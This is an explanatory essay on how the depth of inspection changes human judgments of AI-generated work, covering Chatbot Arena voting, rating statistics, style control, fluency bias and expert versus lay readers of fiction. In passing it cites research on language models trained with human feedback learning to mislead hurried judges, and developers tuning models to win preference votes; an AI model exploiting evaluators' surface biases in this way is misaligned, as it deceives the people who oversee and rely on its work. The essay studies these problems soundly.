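# How depth of inspection changes human verdicts on AI-generated work

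## What inspection depth is and how AI work is judged

Inspection depth is how thoroughly a person examines a piece of work before judging it. People who look quickly at AI-generated text, code or research often judge it differently from people who check it or try to use it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), expert reviewers who read written research ideas scored those from a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) higher than those from human researchers. The LLM's ideas lost that lead after other researchers carried the ideas out.

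A quick verdict is a judgment someone makes in seconds or minutes from reading the output alone. A deep verdict comes after checking the claims, after expert study, or after using the work.

### The parts of inspection depth

Inspection depth consists of the judge's time, expertise, sources, tools and instructions, and a study can change one of these without changing the others. Time is the easiest to record. Expertise is relative to the work. An expert rater has training or a record in the kind of work being judged, and a lay rater has no professional training in it, so a tax lawyer is an expert rater of a tax memo but a lay rater of a Python program. The sources and tools available to the judge might include the documents behind a summary, a search engine, or a computer on which to run the code. Instructions matter because a judge told to check every factual claim will read differently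 from one asked only which answer is nicer.

The last part is whether the judge only reads the work or also uses it, by running the program, sending the email or doing the experiment. People may prefer one version when they read it but do better with another when they use it. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an old experiment on software menus in which participants preferred a two-level menu, although they were much faster and made fewer errors when using a one-level menu.

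Most studies change several of these parts at once, which makes their results hard to attribute. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a public website, now called Arena, where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. To check the quality of these votes, the researchers had graduate students judge a random sample of the same comparisons. The students presumably had more training than the average visitor. They were also told to fact-check carefully, had search engines, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They were judging answers to someone else's question, whereas the original voters knew what they wanted to find out. Where students and visitors disagreed, the design can't show which of these differences was responsible.

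Time alone is also not enough to rank judgments by depth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave judges only ten minutes per program but let them write test cases and run the code. A judge with ten minutes and a working test may well catch a fault that a colleague would miss in an hour of reading. Judging was slower in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), where professionals compared finished work from their own occupations, with the client's request and reference files in front of them. The table shows the range.

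| Judgment | Who judges, and with what | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard vote | Any visitor, reading two answers to his or her own question | No set time | Chiang and colleagues |
| Timed check of an answer or a program | Paid evaluators with the source passage, or programming students who can run the code | 3 minutes (answer), 10 minutes (program) | Wen and colleagues |
| Review of a finished research project | Researchers in the field, with the paper and the code | About 50 minutes | Si and colleagues |
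| Comparison of professional deliverables | Experts in the occupation, with request and reference files | Over an hour | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Carrying out a research idea | Researchers who build and test it | About 100 hours | Si and colleagues |

The time needed for a leaderboard vote can be estimated from the length of the answers. In the Arena data of January 2024, the average answer was 269 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), or roughly 200 words, so an ordinary reader could read both answers in about two minutes. Some voters take less time than that. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller arena on the same pattern and discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained.

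### Comparisons, ratings and agreement

Judges can give two kinds of verdict. In an absolute rating, the judge assesses one output against a standard, for example as correct or incorrect, four out of five, or fit to publish. In a pairwise comparison, the judge decides which of two outputs is better, but not whether either is good enough.

Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because a single grading standard is hard to set across a large and varied crowd. One person's ratings are also inconsistent. Elangovan and colleagues report research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when asked again after a short interval. They add that preferences also shift, mostly when the judge has no strong opinion, though some studies have found two-way choices more consistent than ratings.

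Standards also change over the years. Arena has a button for "both are bad", which makes each vote partly an absolute verdict, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used it to separate absolute from comparative verdicts. In their model of voting, a voter perceives two answers as having qualities q_A and q_B, rejects both if the larger is below r, the least the voter will accept, and otherwise picks the better one. They then looked only at pairs of AI models that had not changed. In fourteen such pairs with many votes in both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% of votes in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend during 2024.

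So comparisons were the steadier measure, but they don't show whether the winner is any good, which is what a buyer most needs to know. Voters may also have rejected more answers either because they raised the threshold r or because they read more closely and noticed flaws, which lowers q. Chen and colleagues count both as becoming "pickier", and the votes don't show which one happened.

The baseline is the human or machine output that an AI output is compared with, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the AI output wins. The way ties are counted can change the reported rate considerably. Suppose an AI system wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 45. Its win rate is 40% if only outright wins count, 47.5% if a tie counts as half a win, and 55% if ties count as wins. Patwardhan and colleagues, who use a human professional's work as the baseline, give wins and ties combined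 as their headline figure. Huang and colleagues count a tie as half a win.

Inter-rater agreement measures how often independent judges reach the same verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, define it as the probability that two randomly chosen judges agree on a randomly chosen question, and note that one can compute it with or without tied votes. Raw agreement can flatter, because two judges who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking. Kappa, a family of statistics, corrects for this. In the common version for two judges,

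kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Say two judges each accept 90 of 100 outputs and give the same verdict on 86. By chance alone they would agree on 82% of outputs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. An agreement of 86% sounds solid, and a kappa of 0.22 doesn't.

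Low agreement among judges can have several causes. Elangovan and colleagues recommend using it to find vague guidelines, but they also list overly complex tasks and unsuitable judges. Judges may also disagree because two answers are about equally good. High agreement does not prove accuracy, because two hurried judges can both accept the same wrong answer. Accepting a wrong or inadequate output as right is a false positive, and agreement statistics cannot detect it when the judges share the error.

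### From votes to leaderboards and training

A leaderboard turns a pile of comparisons into one number per model. Arena does this with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons and which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model gets a score R, and the formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

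On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If model A has 1,100 points and model B has 1,000, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%, of the votes between them. If a third model, C, has 900 points, B should beat C 64% of the time and A should beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. The fitting procedure looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the official rankings.

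The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. The scale therefore has no zero and no pass mark. Huang and colleagues also adopted Arena's method of fitting the ratings, which counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side, like an ordinary tie, so a tie between two useless answers affects the ratings in the same way as a tie between two excellent ones.

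The same votes can also train models. Preference data are collections of pairwise comparisons that developers use for ranking or training, and a reward model learns from them to predict which output a person would prefer. The usual method borrows the Bradley–Terry idea but scores single answers instead of whole chatbots. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that people preferred get higher scores than the answers they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then have the chatbot produce many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The method is affordable because no person needs to read those answers.

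Wen and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "reward", which differ largely in inspection depth. The first is what developers truly want, such as a correct program. Establishing whether an output meets that goal usually takes untimed experts, often several, and is too expensive to do at scale. The second is the verdict of individual people under time pressure, which developers collect in practice. The third is an automatic imitation of those hurried verdicts, which shares their weaknesses and is what the chatbot trains against. One of the reward models in their experiments learned from Chatbot Arena votes, so a visitor's two-minute preference can shape a model as well as rank it.

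### Why easy reading can pass for quality

One possible explanation from psychology for why quick verdicts might err in a consistent direction is processing fluency, the feeling of ease or difficulty that accompanies a mental process such as reading. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people learn over time that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, so they use this feeling as a cue when they cannot check the facts.

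In the classic experiment on repetition, Hasher and colleagues showed people trivia statements and found that they were more inclined to believe the ones they had already seen. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes the standard design, in which participants read a mixture of true and false statements and later judge the truth of some of them together with new ones. On average, they rate the repeated statements as truer. Many researchers have replicated the result, and a meta-analysis found a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation.

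The evidence is weaker when the ease comes from how the text looks. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students statements of the form "City A is in Country B" in colours that were easier or harder to see against a white screen, and the students judged the easily visible ones true more often. But two later experiments in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* found no effect of colour contrast on truth judgments, although participants read the high-contrast statements faster.

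LLMs write fluent prose whether or not the content is right. Elangovan and colleagues argue that evaluators are therefore liable to confuse fluency with truthfulness, most of all when they judge qualities such as factual accuracy that need detailed checking. This seems plausible, but it extrapolates from a robust laboratory result about repeated statements, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer is usually seeing it for the first time.

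*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives more direct evidence that delivery affects votes on AI text. It studied a French government arena that decided at random whether a visitor watched a fresh answer appear as the model wrote it or got a stored answer from the same model all at once. Visitors had seen 265 texts both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once, and voters more often called the all-at-once versions superficial or incorrect. Gradual text may be easier to follow, or it may look as if more work went into it; the data do not separate the two explanations. A judge who checked only the content would have had no reason to treat the two versions differently, because the words were the same.

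Evaluators disagree about how much inspection is enough. Some think many quick comparisons by ordinary users are sufficient, because individual mistakes average out over thousands of votes. Others want experts to read the work carefully, because lay raters tend to miss the same errors and more votes will not correct them. A third group holds that only using or running the work can show how good it is, because some faults cannot be found by reading, however careful.

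## The case for many quick comparisons by ordinary users

The people who run Arena have made the fullest case for quick votes. They point out that much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. In Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a 2024 podcast interview, two of the site's founders gave the example of a draft email. Nobody can mark it right or wrong, and people struggle to score it, but they can usually say which of two drafts is better. Fixed tests also become less reliable as their questions leak into the training data for new models. Arena's visitors bring their own questions, and LMArena, as the company was then called, estimated that around 70% of each month's prompts were new.

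Those prompts cover a lot of ground. Chiang and colleagues sorted them by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest holding about 1% of the total. Some topics separate models much better than others: on a sample of prompts about programming games in Python, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama-2-70B 97% of the time, against 53% on film recommendations. (An AI judge decided those comparisons, so they are evidence about the prompts and say nothing about the voters.)

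Arena doesn't pay its voters and counts this as a strength, because unpaid voters presumably care about the answer, and some are specialists who ask about their own field and whom a labelling firm could not hire. The site had also collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena reported more than 82 million in June 2026. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. With that many votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or about 20 points on the rating scale, and 100,000 votes reduce it to about 2 rating points.

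The boldest argument for the votes is that they measure human satisfaction, which Chiang and colleagues call "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in conference slides. If that is right, a vote is more than a cheap substitute for an expert's opinion, because the person who asked the question is the authority on whether the answer satisfied them. The founders were more modest about whose satisfaction they measure. They told Latent Space that 20–30% of users were developers with coding questions, and said, "We represent the people that come and vote."

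### How far the crowd agrees with experts

The two graduate students whom Chiang and colleagues treated as experts re-judged Arena comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts agreed with the crowd on 73% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the expert and the weaker model. They agreed with each other on 90% of the comparisons involving Llama-2-13B and 79% of those involving GPT-3.5-Turbo.

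These figures overstate how well the judges agree, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of its battles whoever was judging, and two judges could often agree by chance. Against Llama-2-13B, the crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and the first expert preferred it 89% of the time. Two people voting at random in those proportions would agree on about 75% of battles, and the crowd and the expert actually agreed on 73%. If we simplify by treating every verdict as a win or a loss, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranges from slightly below zero to about 0.4 between crowd and expert. Between the experts, it is about 0.5 for one opponent and under 0.2 for the other.

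A leaderboard can still be accurate despite a lot of disagreement over single battles, though, because it only has to get the order of the models right. The crowd picked the same winner as the experts in both match-ups, but by a smaller margin. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 81% with the crowd and 87% and 89% with the experts in one match-up, and 76% against 83% and 89% in the other. Random mistakes would produce this pattern, since they pull every win rate towards 50%. But GPT-4-Turbo was so far ahead that the crowd could hardly have picked the wrong winner. The experiment can't show what happens when two models are close, or when the less accurate one writes more attractively.

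Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the crowd and experts to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Accidental misclicks tend to cancel out over thousands of votes, but a well-written falsehood can mislead many voters in the same direction, and adding more votes doesn't correct that.

### When more votes help and when they hurt

Suppose one of two answers really is better, and each voter independently has a probability p of picking it. The chance that a majority of 101 voters gets it right is the sum of the chances of exactly 51, 52 and so on up to 101 correct votes:

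P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) p^k (1 − p)^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101

If each voter picks the better answer 60% of the time, which is only a little better than guessing, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the worse answer is longer and better laid out, and this sways enough people to lower each voter's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

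| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Arena seldom has many votes on the same pair of answers. It averages votes over different prompts, and a bias that voters share can distort the resulting ranking even if most voters choose well on most prompts. Suppose model A deserves to be 30 rating points ahead of model B on content, but B gains 45 points because voters favor its longer answers. B will win about 52% of the votes between them. A small sample might still put A first by chance, but a very large one will almost certainly put B first. The case for quick votes therefore depends on how much of the crowd's error is noise, which averages out, and how much is shared bias.

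### How noisy the votes are

One way to measure noise is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Three days later, they repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their first choices, and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. They made the same choice in 73.9% of cases (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be chance.

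If each person has a usual choice and departs from it at random, 68% consistency means making the usual choice about 80% of the time. Noise of that size would make a single vote unreliable but would hardly matter in an average of thousands. Asking twice can't reveal a shared bias, however, because someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent.

Careless voters add more noise. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal replaced some of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. Replacing 10% moved two of the three models they followed by five places. They could not estimate how many real voters are that careless, and they doubt that such voters can be identified by their disagreement with others. Four computer science students with unlimited time and clear guidelines also agreed very little about answers to open-ended questions.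 Zhao and colleagues think this sort of disagreement has some value, because it indicates that the models are about equally good on such questions.

The most widely reported result on fragility comes from Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ratings exactly. Removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes made GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview swap places at the top. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes both votes as surprise defeats for one of these two models, against models ranked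 43rd and 45th. Bradley–Terry assigns such upsets a very low probability, so each one lowers a score more than a loss to an equally rated model would.

Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, told The Decoder that the voters in such cases may have mis-clicked or not paid attention. Human inattention may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. On a similar set of comparisons judged by an AI model, removing 9 of 49,938 verdicts changed the leader, and in historical basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Rankings of this kind are fragile whenever the leaders are nearly level. The exception was MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions judged mostly by graduate students, where changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 verdicts. Huang, Shen and colleagues credit the expert judges and the careful questions, and *A Unified Perturbation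 Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Bigger gaps between the models would also make the ranking more stable, so the MT-bench result doesn't show how much the judges' expertise mattered.

Arena answers this sort of objection by publishing the uncertainty in its rankings. Since November 2025 it has given each model a range of possible ranks beside its single rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own, and models whose ranges overlap count as tied. The company had used the same reasoning against earlier critics, who entered one model twice and received scores of 1069 and 1054. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the two intervals overlapped, as they should for identical models. This seems a good reply. The two dropped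 votes discredit the claim that one GPT-4 version was the best model, but do little to discredit the claim that both were near the top.

### The charge that voters reward polish

Surge AI makes a more damaging accusation, that Arena's voters skim for two seconds and pick whichever answer is longer, bolder and fuller of emojis. Surge sells expert ratings, so it has a commercial interest in making this case. Its staff re-judged 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters chose an answer that wrongly equated a 9-inch round cake pan (about 64 square inches) with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one (117 square inches).

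Taken at face value, 52% means that the voters did no better than chance. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how Surge chose the votes, whether its judges knew which answer had won, and how often those judges agreed with one another. When two models are of similar quality, careful judges might disagree with nearly half of all votes, and with each other about as often. Still, the figure is a useful check on the 73% to 83% that Chiang and colleagues found in lopsided match-ups.

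The "two seconds" looks like rhetoric. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers released 6,858 Arena votes on AI-built websites, all from people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the sites. They had filtered out faster votes, so the data don't show how often voters take that long, and trying out a website takes longer than reading an answer. Surge's complaint that there is "no quality control" is out of date. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added a filter in September 2025 that removes votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

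The claim about length and formatting has much better support, some of it from Scale AI's leaderboard. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports on votes by verified users of an in-house chat application, most of whom have degrees. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, which fits the French finding that the same text did better when it appeared gradually. Longer answers may be more complete, but loading time adds nothing to the content. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), on medical uses of AI, warns that fluency, formatting and a confident tone could influence expert judges too. Developers can also exploit such preferences, as Meta did with a version of Llama 4 that Arena described as customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

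### Style control

To correct for style, Arena estimates how much it affects votes and subtracts that effect. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, introduced the method in August 2024 in *Does style matter?*

1. For each battle, count the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in both answers.
2. Convert each count into a proportional difference, (A − B) / (A + B), and put the results on a common scale. Before that rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.
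3. Add these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula as covariates, meaning extra variables that may help to explain the vote.
4. Find the model strengths and style weights that together make the recorded votes most probable, then rank the models by strength alone.

With natural logarithms, the extended formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄))

where each β is a model's strength, each z is one of the four style differences and each γ is the weight of that difference. The regression can separate β from γ because the same model sometimes gives the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If its fortunes rise and fall with length, the formula assigns that part of its success to γ.

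Length mattered most by far. Its weight was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, then being longer by that amount turns an even match into a 56% chance of winning, an advantage of about 43 rating points. The correction moved several models a long way:

| Model (2024) | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
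|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control was at first optional for readers. One founder told Latent Space that making it the default would mean imposing the team's opinion about what should count. Arena has since made it part of the ordinary method, and its FAQ lists the ease of adding such features as a reason for using Bradley–Terry. In August 2025, however, Arena set its search leaderboard to the plain formula by default after noticing that style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added two more covariates for battles inserted into ordinary chats, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

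The regression can overcorrect for style. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together, for example when an answer to a reasoning question sets out its steps. The regression would then attribute some of the answer's real merit to style. The 2024 analysis can't show how much because it used votes that visitors had already cast. Measuring this would require an experiment that varied length while holding content fixed.

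### The errors that remain

Style control can also correct too little, since it adjusts only for the features it measures, such as length and headers. If voters believe a false statement in a short, plain answer and vote for that answer, the model's score still rises, because there is no extra length or formatting to adjust for.

Arena acknowledged in July 2026 that votes may miss factual errors because checking claims is slow. It now has AI search agents check claims from a random sample of battles and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The model with the higher average probability wins the battle on factuality. Readers can turn on a version of the leaderboard that combines these results with the votes and gives factuality a default weight of 25%.

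The agents have checked over two million claims. In ordinary text battles, 87% of the claims were true, and answers contained five checkable claims on average. If errors were independent, only half of answers with five claims would be error-free. Voters' preferences had only a weak positive relation to factuality, and Arena describes the two as "largely orthogonal". Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality rose. So the votes contain little information about factual accuracy, at least, and collecting more of them won't change that.

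Accuracy scores can't replace the votes either. As Arena points out, a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but is useless. Someone still has to judge whether a response addresses the question, and the person who asked it is well placed to do so.

The founders responded to evidence of bias by saying it is "not clear whether that's good or bad". This is reasonable for tone, layout or the wording of an email, because a preference for bullet points is a fact about what people want. That holds even if lay and expert readers would want different things from a short story. The response is much less convincing for the cake pans, because that voter presumably wanted a cake that fitted the pan and would have voted the other way after measuring.

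## The case for careful expert reading

The voter with the cake pans could have found the mistake with a ruler. People who want experts to judge AI work think many faults are harder to catch, because a reader has to know the subject to suspect that anything is wrong. A reader without that knowledge has to judge by visible qualities such as fluency, confidence, length or a scholarly look, and AI systems are good at producing all of these. The argument needs separate evidence that lay raters reward surface qualities and that trained readers are not misled by them.

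### Confident answers and wrong facts

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on automatic tests of factual knowledge and programming, the training closed little or none of the gap between these models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitated answers covered. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers seem to have judged the answers mostly by that style.

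Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied one surface quality by instructing models to answer more or less assertively. They asked crowd workers to mark the errors, then marked a sample themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. The study comes closer to a controlled experiment than most later work, although a model told to sound assertive may also make different claims.

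People with some training in a subject can still miss errors. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from a help site for programmers and found incorrect information in 52% of them. A small group of programmers then compared some of these answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, often because it was thorough and well written, and overlooked the wrong information 39% of the time. They were most likely to miss errors they could have confirmed only by running code or reading documentation.

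All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The judges' weakness has probably changed less. When Arena checked claims in 2026, it also found only a weak relation between what voters liked and what was true.

### Citations

A citation is meant to help readers check a claim, but readers who don't follow it see only a sign of scholarship. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied public votes on chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win, even when the cited pages did not support the claims.

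Researchers seem to respond differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two collections of votes on answers to scientific questions, one from 102 researchers and one from 31 annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them. Both groups had access to the cited sources. The analysis controlled for the answers' other features, including length and content. In the larger collection, with 12,249 comparisons, a lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning. Spreading the citations over more sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance.

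The smaller collection has only 169 comparisons but shows the same two preferences, at 6.5 and 11.7 points. Its judges also penalised answers by about 10 points when the citations did not match the reference list. The penalty is sensible, but a judge can notice a mismatch without opening a source, so it doesn't show that the judges read the sources they had.

The same data give some reason to doubt that experts ignore surface qualities such as length. In the smaller collection, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length was associated with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning, a larger effect than any of those for citations. In the larger collection, length made no reliable difference. These results are correlations, and the longer answers may have been more complete. Still, Hou and colleagues warn that experts also take lazy shortcuts, and suggest giving them explicit citation criteria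 and tools that bring up the relevant passages.

Experts can also prefer polished prose. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took passages from research papers written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5 improve the wording. Twenty researchers in natural language processing, the field the papers came from, compared 200 originals with their polished versions. Overall, they found the polished versions clearer and more exciting, though not reliably more trustworthy. Five of them gave interviews afterwards and were generally negative about AI writing, which doesn't fit well with the ratings. This was a pilot study with two judges per pair. Clear wording is a merit in a scientific paper, so the researchers had not necessarily been fooled.

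### Fiction judged by trained writers

The fullest comparison of lay and expert readers concerns fiction, where readers have no correct answer to look up. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all with a Master of Fine Arts degree or studying for one. The writers produced 150 passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

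The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, without being told who had written which. No writer judged their own work. Both groups chose which passage was better written and which came closer to the author's style. For the style question, they also saw a passage by the real author. Three experts and 19 or 21 general readers judged each pair, so the experts supplied 1,440 of the 10,920 judgments.

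The study gives its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it compares the odds that a reader picks the AI passage with the odds that a reader picks the human one. If p is the share of pairs in which readers pick the AI passage, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

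A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human writers. Because the odds are squared, the ratios make preferences look stronger than they are. If readers pick the AI passage 70% of the time, the odds are 2.33 for the AI passage and 0.43 for the human one, which gives a ratio of 5.4. The table converts each ratio back into a percentage. Its last two columns cover a second round with models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works.

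| Readers and question | Odds ratio, ordinary prompting | AI passage chosen | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | AI passage chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

With ordinary prompting, the experts chose the human passage over the AI one on quality nearly three times as often as the reverse, while the general readers had a mild but clear preference for the AI passage. The general readers had no significant preference on style.

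The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. With ordinary prompting, their kappa was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, against 0.10 and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers' preference for AI prose is therefore an average over people who mostly disagreed about which passages were good. The experts' agreement shows that they were responding to something in common, but this could be a taste they learned in similar programmes, whose students also wrote the human passages.

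Fine-tuning the models changed the experts' verdict. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on that author's books and had it write a new passage. The experts now chose the AI passage 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. When the researchers pooled both groups of readers, the AI version won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. The general readers still favoured AI by a wider margin than the experts did. The study used only short passages, so it doesn't test whether a model can sustain a plot or a character over a whole book.

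This weakens the first result as evidence that trained readers see through AI prose, but it does less to weaken the case for consulting them. Fine-tuning moved the experts' choices on quality by 31 percentage points and the general readers' by 13, so the experts would have given a developer a much clearer signal of whether the extra training had made a difference.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment, with 28 writers, the same number of authors and a smaller group of 131 lay judges, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases with ordinary prompting, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. Both figures are further from 50% than those in the table, possibly because they count majority verdicts. If three judges each independently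 prefer the human passage 73.5% of the time, the majority will prefer it 82.7% of the time.

This paper adds the reasons the judges gave. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and syntax. The lay comments fit the idea that people mistake ease of reading for quality, although ease of reading is also a good reason to enjoy a story. The researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their favourites were AI-generated. Many said they no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing.

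### Quality or the habits of AI prose

The experts may have recognised the AI passages in the first round and marked them down for that reason. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages produced by ordinary prompting and only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. With each one-unit rise in Pangram's score, the odds that an expert would choose a passage for its style fell by a factor of six. General readers were much less sensitive to whatever the program was detecting.

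Two explanations fit this pattern. Clichés are a fault in literary prose whoever writes them, so the experts may have disliked the clichés themselves while Pangram's scores reflected the same words. Or the clichés may have revealed that the text was AI-written, and the experts may have disliked it for that reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the density of clichés accounts for 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices, and that three measures of style together account for 25%. The rest could come from subtler faults or from experts simply recognizing AI writing. Some habits of AI fiction have nothing to do with sentence style. In StoryScope, a study described in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, AI-written narrators explicitly explained the story's theme 77% of the time.

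We can't use fine-tuning to distinguish between the explanations, because it removes the habits but also changes the writing in other ways. A better test would be to have human writers adopt the typical habits of AI prose and see whether experts mark their work down as much as they do AI writing.

Recognising AI prose doesn't always lead to a lower mark. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) compared stories of up to five sentences that 60 people and 60 LLMs wrote from three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". On a five-point scale for creativity, two experts gave the human stories an average of 3.58 and the AI stories 2.33, while 96 lay raters gave the human stories 2.45 and the AI stories 3.65. The lay raters preferred the AI stories even though they guessed correctly 81% of the time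 whether a person or a machine had written a story. The experts guessed correctly 94% of the time.

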